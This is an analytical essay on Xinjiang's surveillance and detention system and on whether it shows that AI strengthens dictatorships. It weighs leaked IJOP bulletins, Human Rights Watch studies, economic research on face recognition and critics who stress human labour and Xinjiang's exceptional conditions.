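# Xinjiang as evidence that AI strengthens authoritarian rule

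## The surveillance system in Xinjiang and how it is known

Xinjiang is a region in the far north-west of China. About 13 million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other mostly Muslim peoples, known together as Turkic Muslims, live there alongside a large population of Han, China's majority ethnic group. Since 2017 the Chinese government has locked up a great many Turkic Muslims without trial. It has watched the rest through cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and a police computer system that sends officials the names of people to investigate. Writers who argue that artificial intelligence helps dictatorships cite Xinjiang more often than any other place. Whether the case supports them depends on how much the software contributed to the repression. There is strong evidence that the repression was severe, but the software's contribution is harder to establish, because outsiders have had to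 infer it from leaked papers, government tenders, the accounts of people who left, and a single copy of a mobile phone app.

China has held formal control of Xinjiang since the 18th century. Uyghurs, who number nearly 11 million, have long faced economic and political discrimination, and tensions with the Han and the government have at times turned violent. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), Uyghurs rioted in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 2009 and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han. Deadly attacks on civilians in several Chinese cities began in 2013. In 2014, a bombing struck a market in Urumqi and the government launched its Strike Hard Campaign "against Violent Terrorism".

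Mass detention came later. On 29 August 2016 the Communist Party put Chen Quanguo, previously its chief in Tibet, in charge of Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's statement *China* (2026) dates the sharp escalation from his appointment. Police began to fill political education camps, where officials hold people without trial for indoctrination. No outsider has been able to count the inmates, but the usual estimate is one million, which would be about one in thirteen of the region's Turkic Muslims, counting children. Rates varied by area, and ICIJ cites reports that police in some southern villages had orders to detain nearly 40% of adults.

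### From sensor to detention

Surveillance in Xinjiang centres on a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). In March 2016 China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract for a program meant to predict terrorism by collating data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity. Outsiders first learned how the authorities were using the platform from Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018), which was based on interviews and on procurement notices, the tenders and contract awards that Chinese authorities publish. Human Rights Watch classed the IJOP as predictive policing, which uses data to pick out people or places for police attention before any crime is known.

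Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) gives the fullest account of the data that goes into the platform. Some comes from cameras, including some with face recognition or night vision, from "wifi sniffers" that collect the identifying addresses of phones and computers within range, and from the entry systems of schools and housing estates. The platform also draws on parcel records, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers have had to swipe an identity card since July 2016. At some checkpoints, equipment reads identifiers off people's phones without their knowledge as they walk through. Officials collect the rest by hand. On home visits that families apparently cannot refuse, they type in a person's height, blood type, car colour, religious status and contacts abroad. All of this data is linked by the person's national identity number.

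When a record departs from what the rules treat as normal, the platform sends an alert to an official's phone as an "investigative mission". An alert about electricity, for example, shows the meter reading and the dates of the unusual consumption. The official goes to ask about it and picks an answer from a menu: the person has new appliances, is renovating, is a farmer, owns tools with no reasonable domestic use, or has "no explanation". The official then marks whether the police should investigate further and sends the form back. Other alerts concern a driver who fills up a car registered to somebody else, a phone that has dropped off the network, or a resident who has stayed abroad "too long". Relatives also come under suspicion, even those of a person who has only taken out a new phone number.

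The police may then interrogate the person, and some people are sent to camps. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), which analyzed a leaked list of detainees, found no sign that prosecutors or courts were involved in these detentions, although the Chinese constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest. People the authorities consider a lesser threat keep some freedom but may not leave their home district, enter public places or go abroad.

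Face recognition is most visible at the checkpoints that enforce those limits. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* recounts how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned an identity card and looked into the camera at a shopping-mall checkpoint in the summer of 2019. An alarm sounded at once and the guards pulled Zhou aside. Zhou belongs to the Hui, a Chinese Muslim people who are not Turkic. The camera could match a face to a card, but it was the card that recorded ethnicity. Outside the home police precinct, Zhou's usual way past the scanner was to tell the guards the card had been forgotten and pretend to be a wealthy Han student with no time for mall security.

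A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim told a similar story. Alim could go anywhere for a week after release from a police detention centre. Then an orange alarm went off at the entrance to a mall, and police told Alim that they updated the list every day and that it would be better to stay home. In Alim's case, and probably in Zhou's, the equipment identified the person and an existing list or record determined what happened next.

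According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities have since also used the data to screen applicants for police jobs, choose model party members and, in Turpan, select politically reliable Uyghurs for "labor transfer" to factories elsewhere in China. A January 2020 procurement document records that CETC built an IJOP for about $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, the region with the country's highest concentration of Hui. It is unclear how the police there use it.

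### The rules behind the flags

Much of this detail comes from a single analysis of the IJOP app by Human Rights Watch. In early 2018 the group obtained a copy of the version published on 20 November 2017 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to examine it. The researchers had no username or password, and they never logged in or connected to the central servers. They read the source code, rebuilt the screens they could, and showed the screenshots to a person familiar with the app, who recognised it. Their work is good evidence of what officials had to ask and report, but much weaker evidence of how the central system chose the people to ask about. Human Rights Watch itself describes that system as largely a black box.

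The app lists 51 network tools that officials must treat as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram and many virtual private networks, which let users get round censorship. It also lists 36 "person types" for special attention. Suspicious conduct includes not socialising with neighbours, often avoiding the front door, giving money to mosques, and preaching the Quran without permission. Most of the criteria don't mention religion or ethnicity, and the platform seems to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang, including Han people. The detentions nevertheless fell on Turkic Muslims, so something besides the criteria must have helped determine who was detained, presumably the officials' own orders and judgement.

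The app also monitors the officials who use it. It logs their location whenever they submit a report and scores them on the tasks they complete, and their superiors use it to assign and check their work. Much of the software serves to manage a large workforce in ordinary ways.

Human Rights Watch wrongly reported in the first edition of the study that the app used Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, to match faces to identity photos. The app does have a function for this, but the Face++ code was in the log-in screen and did not work. Megvii stated that nobody had ever actively used the account in the code. Human Rights Watch published a correction, but the original claim still circulates.

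The study's researchers found that much of the IJOP appeared to run on simple "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating a person who drives a car registered to someone else. It was unclear to what extent the central system used big-data algorithms to analyse what it had collected, and the researchers thought the platform might well be cruder than the authorities advertised. People write rules like these, whereas machine-learning software derives its rules from data. The face-recognition cameras use machine learning, but nothing in the app shows that it is used to choose suspects.

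Leaked government papers allow a partial check. In November 2019 ICIJ and its media partners published the China Cables, which include four secret bulletins about the IJOP from June 2017. Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, had sent them to local party and police chiefs. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) concerns at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card. The Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) targets 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Either search would be simple to write for someone with access to the database. A third bulletin mentions "tags" on people and weights for the harm each tag indicates, which suggests some kind of score, but it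 doesn't describe how the weights were set.

Some experts describe the IJOP as far more advanced. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating Chinese documents at the US contractor SOS International, told ICIJ that it is a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. ICIJ acknowledged in the same article that the algorithm behind the lists is unknown. Neither the app nor the bulletins support Mulvenon's description, but they cannot refute it either, because outsiders have not seen the central system. In 2017 CETC, the Xinjiang police and researchers from the Ministry of Public Security set up a laboratory in Urumqi, and its list of research topics suggests that they at least wanted to predict behaviour from phone and checkpoint data.

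The most quoted figure from the bulletins is the number of Uyghurs who used Zapya (Kuai Ya in Chinese), an app that passes files between phones without an internet connection and that many Muslims use to share religious material. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs 'One by One' for Using a Mobile App* puts the number at more than 1.8 million and reports that officials flagged users for investigation, which readers can easily take to mean all of them. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives a slightly different total and attributes suspicious connections to only some of the users.

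In the original document, the Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), officials counted 1,869,310 Uyghur users since July 2016 and compared them with other lists, such as "unauthorized imams", associates of those imams, and associates of people who had gone abroad and stayed there. That left 40,557 people with "harmful tags", about 2% of the total. The order to investigate one by one and report back within three days comes directly after this smaller number, while the 1.8 million is the pool the police searched.

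Just having the app could still be dangerous. *Le Monde* found a computer scientist from Urumqi whom the authorities had sent to a detention centre twice, for 30 days each time, for downloading it.

### What officials did with the names

Between the alert and the camp stood a human being who was supposed to check. The best evidence of what that check amounted to is the Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), dated 25 June. In the week from 19 to 25 June the IJOP sent local authorities in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The bulletin gives these outcomes:

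| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

Officials therefore locked up 16,389 people, or 67% of those on the list. Reviewers had not cleared the 5,508. Among them, the bulletin mentions residents who had moved away, people with false or borrowed identity papers, dead people whose documents were still in use, and people whom nobody could find. Without the 5,508, the share in custody rises to 87%. The bulletin has no category for people whom an official visited, questioned and cleared. Even if all 419 unexplained cases were such people, they would make up less than 2% of the list.

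The text points to pressure from above at least as much as to blind trust in a computer. In it, the authorities complained of "mediocre handling", ordered the prefectures to try harder, and treated every person whom officials could not check as a hidden danger. They also allowed discretion for people they valued. A public official found to have done nothing wrong could settle the matter with a written guarantee, and a student could be let off with "criticism and education guidance". Reviewers with orders like these would probably have detained most of the people on any list, whether a person or a computer had compiled it.

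An official who had worked with the IJOP described that pressure to Human Rights Watch in mid-2019. At first, the official said, they arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a banned group or taken part in riots. Once they were given quotas, they began to arrest people at random, including drunkards, street fighters, people who argued with neighbours and people who were lazy, and accused them all of extremism. In the platform's early days, anyone marked "suspicious" at the evaluation was taken into custody. Later, officials rarely marked anyone suspicious. They could not keep up with the alerts, so when the system had lost track of someone, they would ask that person a leading question, such as whether they had been working in the fields, and fill in the form to match.

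This is one person's account, and the bulletin covers one week in the south at the height of the campaign. If both are right, officials used the same platform throughout, but first detained nearly everyone on the lists and later let nearly everyone through. The change would have come from their orders and fatigue.

In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees". It names more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture whom the authorities detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it to Radio Free Asia, which passed it to Human Rights Watch. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers from the list also appear on an official Chinese blacklist. That is weak support, but the same source had supplied recordings whose coordinates lie inside a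 known camp complex.

The list also contained a foreign telephone number that still worked. The sister of a detainee answered it. The group calls the detainee Ms. T, and the list gives the reason for her detention as "links to sensitive countries". Ms. T had received four calls from that number in March 2017, and the list records their length to the second. No village official would know that, so this entry almost certainly began with an automatic search of phone records.

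Many other entries give quite different reasons. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. Another had not paid the rent on his land. Some people were sent to the camps for being "generally untrustworthy" or for being born after 1980. This sort of information comes from neighbours, village cadres and old police files, even if someone later typed it into the platform. That is a reason to keep the qualifier in the group's own summary, that the IJOP "apparently" flagged the people on the list. The list's title supports the claim that the platform flagged them, as does a column giving the batch in which it picked out each person. But the column of reasons seems to contain officials' explanations, which may not be what triggered the alert.

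Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the detainees. They accused none of these people of committing, plotting or inciting violence, and about four in five of them were on the list because of a relative.

### The government's account

The Chinese government kept the camps secret until October 2018, when satellite images and eyewitness accounts had made denial impossible. Xinjiang's governor, Shohrat Zakir, then acknowledged what he called vocational training institutions for people suspected of terrorism or extremism. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. The authorities also maintain that systems like the IJOP let them target criminals "with precision".

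When the China Cables appeared, the Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news". In a statement that ICIJ printed at length, the embassy said that there are no detention camps, that trainees learn Mandarin, law and job skills, and that they can go home regularly. It also said that there were thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016 and none in the three years since.

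This account is right that the riots and attacks happened and that people died in them. The total amount of violence is difficult to establish because the government controls the information. A lull in attacks would not show that the targeting was precise, because detaining a large part of the population might have the same effect. The account is weakest in its description of the camps. Another of the leaked papers is a manual for running them, which Zhu Hailun approved in 2017. It requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes, and keep "students" for at least a year. Mulvenon, who specializes in authenticating such papers, found that the leaked papers matched the format of Chinese classified documents in every respect.

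### The region in 2026

In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the abuses in Xinjiang "may constitute" crimes against humanity, a finding that Beijing dismissed. Three years later, Amnesty International's *China* (2025) reported that families of detainees said their suffering continued. Human Rights Watch reported in August 2026 that the crackdown was still severe, with continuing abuses including mass surveillance, travel restrictions and pressure on Uyghurs abroad. It gave no technical detail. The app and the leaked lists are at least seven years old, so they are a poor guide to the software the police use today.

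Some of the camps appear to have closed, but official figures indicate that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are in prison. A May 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that Xinjiang appears to have more prison capacity per person than anywhere else in the world. It is unclear whether IJOP data contributed to the prisoners' sentences, but the bulletin of 25 June 2017 ordered police to assemble data on suspects' behaviour and relationships into a "chain of evidence" for prosecutors and courts.

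## The argument that Xinjiang shows technology favoring tyranny

*Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (The Atlantic, 2018), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is the best-known essay on how AI helps dictators, but it never mentions Xinjiang. It treats democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. With 20th-century technology, this concentration was inefficient because nobody at the centre could process the information fast enough to decide well. Harari gives this as one reason why the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States and why its economy lagged behind.

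Machine learning might reverse this, because it can process enormous amounts of information centrally and works better with more data. A government that ignores privacy and puts everything about a billion people into one database will get much better algorithms than one that respects privacy and holds partial records on a million. In Harari's medical example, a regime that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical data would gain an immense advantage in genetics over societies that keep such data private.

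The tyranny thesis is mainly about which kind of state will run its economy and science better. Harari hedges it with "may" and "might", mentions blockchain as a technology that could conceivably work against tyranny, and asks readers to help keep data from concentrating in too few hands.

The essay makes a separate argument about surveillance. Its existing example is the West Bank, where, according to Harari, Israel has built a prototype of a total-surveillance regime. Microphones, cameras, drones and spy software track Palestinians' calls, posts and journeys, and algorithms pick out possible threats, so that surprisingly few soldiers can control about 2.5 million people. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photo of himself at work, next to a bulldozer, with the caption "Good morning!" Facebook's translation software misread the Arabic as "Hurt them". Israeli forces suspected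 he was planning to run people over and arrested him, then released him when they found the mistake. Harari's example of a dictatorship is an imagined future North Korea, where people wear bracelets that track their blood pressure and brain activity, and anyone who reacts angrily to a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in the gulag the next day.

The West Bank is an awkward example for an essay about tyranny, because Harari introduces Israel in a passage about democracies that build surveillance systems. If the system works as described, it is evidence that a state can use fewer soldiers than before to control people who have no vote in its elections, but not that dictatorships are gaining on democracies. Xinjiang, which is ruled by a one-party state, fits the essay's title much better, and other writers soon used it as the example.

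### How Xinjiang became the standard example

In *Data Leviathan*, published in The New York Review of Books in 2019, Kenneth Roth and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch described a "new totalitarianism" in Xinjiang that rests on the state's collection and analysis of personal information instead of state ownership of property. They expected other governments to copy it.

Their explanation is largely that technology saves labour. In an earlier age, they argue, officials would have had to search a store of information like Xinjiang's by hand, and could have followed only selected people. Machine learning and data analytics now let the police find suspicious patterns, such as "overuse" of electricity, that even a trained detective might miss.

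The evidence does not fully support the electricity example, since a simple rule like those in the IJOP app is enough to flag a high meter reading. Roth and Wang also admit that many of the systems did not yet work as intended. Front-line officers were not motivated to collect data accurately, and software from different companies was not fully compatible.

Roth and Wang also make an argument that doesn't depend on the software being sophisticated. A torturer knows the work is wrong, but an officer filling in a form on a phone is doing something close to routine police work, and nobody in particular is responsible for the arrest that follows. Technology may therefore make it easier to find people willing to carry out repression, even when it doesn't reduce the number needed.

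Ross Andersen made the most sweeping version of the argument the following year, also in The Atlantic. *The Panopticon Is Already Here* (2020) called Xinjiang's Muslims a "test population" and the region a laboratory where Xi Jinping could fine-tune surveillance before extending it to the rest of China. It argued that with AI, Xi could build the most oppressive authoritarian apparatus in history without the manpower Mao had needed.

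Some of Andersen's examples do involve work that would otherwise take a great many people. Police made Uyghurs install phone apps that can scan chat logs for Quran verses and images for Arabic script. In 2018 an activist hacked into a face-recognition system, apparently connected to the government, that could pick out Uyghurs by their features.

Andersen argued that the model was spreading. He reported that CETC, the company behind the IJOP, had pilot projects in Zhejiang, Guangdong and Shenzhen, which the company described as groundwork for a nationwide rollout. He wrote that China was also exporting surveillance tools to dozens of actual and would-be autocracies, and that within a few years dictators would be able to "plug and play" complete systems. Much of this was a forecast, and Andersen acknowledged that systems on this scale were still in development, that turf wars kept agencies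 from combining their data, and that one government camera had mistaken a face on the side of a bus for a jaywalker.

Josh Chin and Liza Lin's book *Surveillance State* (2022) applies the argument about labour to Xinjiang's recent past. In an extract published by Macmillan, they write that the region had been heavily surveilled for years, but the old systems took huge amounts of manual work. The authorities brought in digital sensors to make it easier to monitor Uyghurs and other Turkic minorities.

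By 2026 the example was familiar enough to need no explanation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. One of his reasons is that China has already deployed AI-based surveillance, "including in the repression of Uyghurs". He mentions the Uyghurs only in a parenthesis, and his argument does not depend on the example.

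Amodei's argument is about AI far more powerful than anything the Xinjiang police had. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and those people often have limits on how inhumane they will be. Powerful AI would remove that check. It might also read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so. In 2018, Harari made the related point that AI is dangerous because it will probably always obey its masters.

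Amodei writes that surveillance on this scale does not exist today, even in China. In his essay, Xinjiang is therefore evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to do, but it is little evidence of future AI's capabilities. Xinjiang is also a poor example of human reluctance limiting repression, because the government found enough people to run the camps. According to Roth and Wang, it also regularly sent a million employees to stay in the homes of Turkic Muslims and report on them.

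### The argument step by step

These writers each supply parts of an argument that none of them sets out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Watching everyone used to take more labour than a state could afford.
2. In Xinjiang, the authorities used data systems to watch a whole population.
3. Repression on a new scale followed.
4. The tools are cheap to copy, and China exports them.
5. AI therefore shifts the balance toward dictatorship everywhere.

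There is good evidence that the authorities watched the whole population and detained people on a huge scale. But the argument holds only if the software caused the detentions, or at least made them much more extensive. If Chen Quanguo's police would have filled the camps anyway, a dictator who bought the same software would not get the same result.

A buyer would also need the other resources the Chinese government brought to Xinjiang, which would be expensive to reproduce even if the software is cheap to copy. Roth and Wang list tens of thousands of new police officers, thousands of new police stations and checkpoints, and a much larger security budget.

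The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean only that AI helps a state repress a minority it already wants to repress, or it could mean, as Harari claims, that AI will let dictatorships govern and compete better than democracies. Xinjiang could support the first claim if the software contributed enough to the repression. It could not support Harari's claim however well the software worked, because locking up a large part of a region's workforce is not evidence of good economic management, and the case includes no comparison with a democracy.

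We can't even tell from Xinjiang whether the central database led to better decisions, which is the mechanism Harari proposes. For that, we would need to know how often the IJOP was right about people. The leaked bulletins don't show this, and "right" would be hard to define anyway in a campaign that treated ordinary religious practice as a threat.

Most dictators probably care more about a third possibility, that AI will keep them in power. Xinjiang is weak evidence for this too, because Turkic Muslims there make up about 1% of China's population and could hardly have overthrown the Party.

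### Face recognition and unrest across China

The best statistical evidence on whether AI helps a dictatorship keep control comes from China as a whole. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, studied whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, whether it reduces later unrest, and what happens to the companies that sell it.

They measured unrest using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world, and counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They measured purchases by searching nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found 28,023 between public security agencies and companies that make face-recognition AI. They then followed each prefecture, the level of government below the province, from quarter to quarter.

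Police bought more face-recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, face-recognition contracts in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it.

Some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather. On a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder or rain affects whether unrest breaks out there too, but it is unlikely to affect software contracts months later in any other way. They found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when they counted only the unrest that the weather predicted.

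It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where there is most trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually brings unrest. Where police already had one standard deviation more face recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in both face recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and public banks, also had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that prefectures with more police face recognition were simply better governed.

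The study also offers some support for the idea that AI saves labour. A year after police departments bought the technology, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. In Xinjiang, however, the police expanded enormously while installing the technology.

The evidence that face recognition reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases of it. In two of the four main versions of the test, the reduction is significant only at the 10% level. Although the weather is random, the amount of software that police own is not, so another change in policing could explain part of the effect. Controlling for police hiring, however, made almost no difference. News reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted local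 unrest of this kind, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

The companies benefited too. Within two years of a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, about five of them for commercial customers. Such companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another public body in a place with similar unrest. There was no sign that companies without contracts lost out.

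This comes closer to Harari's claim than anything from Xinjiang does, because it suggests that political repression can stimulate innovation as well as suppress protest. But the study does not compare China with any democracies, and it counts software releases, most of which are minor advances. Beraja and colleagues point out that governments and innovation can reinforce each other in democracies too, and give the example of DARPA, the US military research agency whose work led to the internet. They also say they do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

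The data include contracts from Xinjiang, but the results for companies held when the economists excluded them. The regional government signed almost 40% of Xinjiang's police AI contracts, and the main analysis leaves out all contracts at that level. The study measures the effect of face recognition on public unrest and does not cover the IJOP or detentions. It provides some support for the claim that AI helps the Chinese police keep control in general, but leaves open how much AI contributed in Xinjiang.

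Beraja and colleagues note that Russia already uses face recognition for political control and is among the leading producers of it. They worry that autocrats elsewhere will import the Chinese technology, but they describe the evidence that this is happening as anecdotal and quote Andersen's article in The Atlantic as their example.

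## Objections: how much AI did, and whether Xinjiang is typical

The argument from Xinjiang to dictatorships in general holds only if software accounted for much of the repression there and other governments could get similar results from it. Critics dispute both claims. Some also argue that AI will leave dictators worse informed than before, the reverse of what Harari predicted.

### People did most of the work

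The campaign in Xinjiang used a great deal of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 cadres, meaning officials and other state employees, into villages to visit residents and report on them. According to Human Rights Watch, a separate home-stay programme grew to involve about a million officials, roughly as many people as the camps are thought to have held.

The police expanded too. The scholars Adrian Zenz and James Leibold tracked job advertisements and found that Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year after Chen Quanguo took over, many times the usual number. Many were for low-ranking assistants, and many of the recruits were themselves Uyghurs. They staffed thousands of "convenience police stations", small street-corner posts that stood only a few hundred metres apart in city centres.

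The political scientist Minxin Pei makes the same point about China as a whole in *The Sentinel State* (2024), arguing that surveillance there rests on labour and party organisation. Party committees coordinate the police with employers, universities and neighbourhood offices. Local police keep lists of people to watch, and informants, whom Pei puts at around 1% of the population, report on everyone else. Most of this existed before the cameras, though technology has made it more effective. If Pei is right, another government might copy the tools cheaply but could not get the same results without the Party's reach into workplaces and villages.

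The authorities might have been able to fill the camps without the software, since earlier governments locked up people on this scale with paper files. In 1937 the Soviet leadership gave each region a quota of people to shoot or send to camps, and the secret police arrested about 1.5 million people in two years. In February 1944 about 100,000 Soviet troops and police deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush in about a week. They took everybody, so they did not need to work out who was dangerous.

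Xinjiang falls somewhere between these cases. The police took a much larger share of the population than Stalin's did in 1937 and 1938, but they left most people at home, so they had to choose whom to detain. Officials with quotas could have chosen from old police files and neighbours' gossip, and the leaked lists suggest they often did. The internment would probably have been possible without the IJOP, though with somewhat different victims. It is harder to see how the police could have controlled the people outside the camps in the same way, because a guard with a paper list cannot check every shopper at every mall against a file that changes daily.

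People did the work, but many of them used the data systems to find out where to go. In the June 2017 week that the leaked bulletin covers, officials sent more than 15,000 people on the IJOP's lists to the camps. A million detentions over two years would average about 10,000 a week for the whole region, so the IJOP must have been a main source of names at that point.

Better AI could also take over much of the labour. The app's "if a, then b" rules were crude, and officials had to do the rest. Current language models can read the contents of a phone, ask a resident about an electricity bill and judge whether the answer is plausible. An autocrat who repeated the campaign with today's technology might therefore need far fewer people to decide whom to detain. The number needed to carry out the detentions might stay about the same, because language models cannot guard a dormitory.

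There is some evidence that Chinese officials want to use language models this way, but less evidence that they do. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes users whom the company had banned from ChatGPT. One, probably connected to a government entity, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. Another user, supposedly working for a government client, wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan foreign social media for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content.

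Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any surveillance. OpenAI could not confirm that the state had used either tool, and it described the activity as individual use, not large-scale adoption by institutions. The user who proposed the travel warning used AI to write the proposal. The warning itself would not need a language model, since matching bookings against a police list is the sort of thing the IJOP already did.

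According to Korea JoongAng Daily (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that Beijing was developing language models to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, so that the state could monitor text, video and audio in those languages. The models would replace workers who are scarce, since a police force can hire checkpoint guards far more easily than people it trusts who read Uyghur well.

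A year later these systems still seemed to have large gaps. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the summer of 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching, forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and requires local governments to improve their early warning of risks in the "ethnicity sector". Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically supply enough labour to enforce it. But they report that AI policing in minority languages is weaker than most people assume. Chinese authorities have built up language data, but commercial models have not benefited, and the models tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian.

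That test measures the models' safeguards more than their ability to understand. A model that can write hate speech in Kazakh must have learned some Kazakh, and the police could use a different model from the one sold to the public. The test does suggest that in late 2026 the controls Chinese companies put on their products worked poorly outside Mandarin.

AI has not visibly saved China money either. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. He thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost much. Even in online censorship, the easiest task for software, human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases. The best evidence that AI replaces police is therefore still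 the finding by Beraja and colleagues that police departments hired fewer officers after buying face recognition, but that finding concerns the rest of China more than Xinjiang.

### Xinjiang as an exception

Even if the software mattered a lot in Xinjiang, it might not matter as much elsewhere. Critics of Beijing often call the region a colony, because a government dominated by one people rules another there and moved in settlers to help it do so. Money was hardly a constraint. Zenz calculates that Xinjiang's spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan. The state also faced almost no consequences at home for detaining the wrong person, because the people it detained had no vote, no lawyer and few sympathisers among the Han majority.

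Han citizens are in a stronger position, as the government found during the pandemic. Its health-code system gave everyone a green, yellow or red status, and a red code could confine a person to their home. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns, many holding blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions. It also detained some of the protesters. Economic strain contributed to the reversal too, but nothing like the protests happened on behalf of the people in the camps.

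Surveillance in the rest of China is also less organised than the Xinjiang example suggests. The broadest evidence is in ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), for which Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from between 2004 and mid-May 2020. They found officials buying surveillance equipment everywhere from the largest cities to tiny hamlets. But coordination among the systems was "partial at best", and it was uncertain how well they worked.

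Procurement notices are good evidence of what officials wanted and paid for, but not of whether anyone connected the cameras, so some of the uncertainty about how well the surveillance worked comes from the limits of the source. Despite this uncertainty, Batke and Ohlberg judged that surveillance in China differs dramatically from other countries' in both scale and execution.

Human Rights Watch's 2019 study of the IJOP app gave the main reply to the claim that Xinjiang is exceptional. It found that Xinjiang's systems were unusually intrusive but similar in basic design to those that police were planning and installing throughout China. The platform that CETC built in Yinchuan is one example. C4ADS, a Washington research group, has found a common architecture in four regions. The Ethnic Unity Law extends the duty to give early warning of ethnic "risks" to the whole country.

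So Xinjiang's system is fairly typical in design but not in how officials used it, since no other region of China is known to have detained anything like the same share of its people. Yinchuan and the Ethnic Unity Law suggest that the model may spread first to other minorities, who are in much the same position as the Uyghurs, rather than to the Han majority. That would harm Hui and Mongolians, but it would not show that AI helps a dictatorship control a population that could overthrow it.

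The evidence from abroad is mostly about sales. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted 75 countries using AI surveillance in 2019, and Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries. He also found that advanced democracies were more likely to use it than closed autocracies were, so a purchase is weak evidence that a country is becoming more authoritarian. Chinese officials have also offered to share their methods. *The Global Implications of China's "Ethnic Unity" Law* (Criner and Szadziewski, 2026) quotes the diplomat Jiang Duan telling delegates in Geneva in 2019 that the Xinjiang experience "can be introduced to other countries". Criner and Szadziewski, who write for a Uyghur advocacy group, are right to find the offer alarming, but it is even weaker evidence than a sale.

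A few cases go further. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan security officers break into the messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine, and that police then stopped his planned concerts and arrested dozens of his supporters. Huawei denied it. If the report is accurate, a Chinese company helped a government suppress its opponents, but it did so with spyware and skilled staff, and AI played little part.

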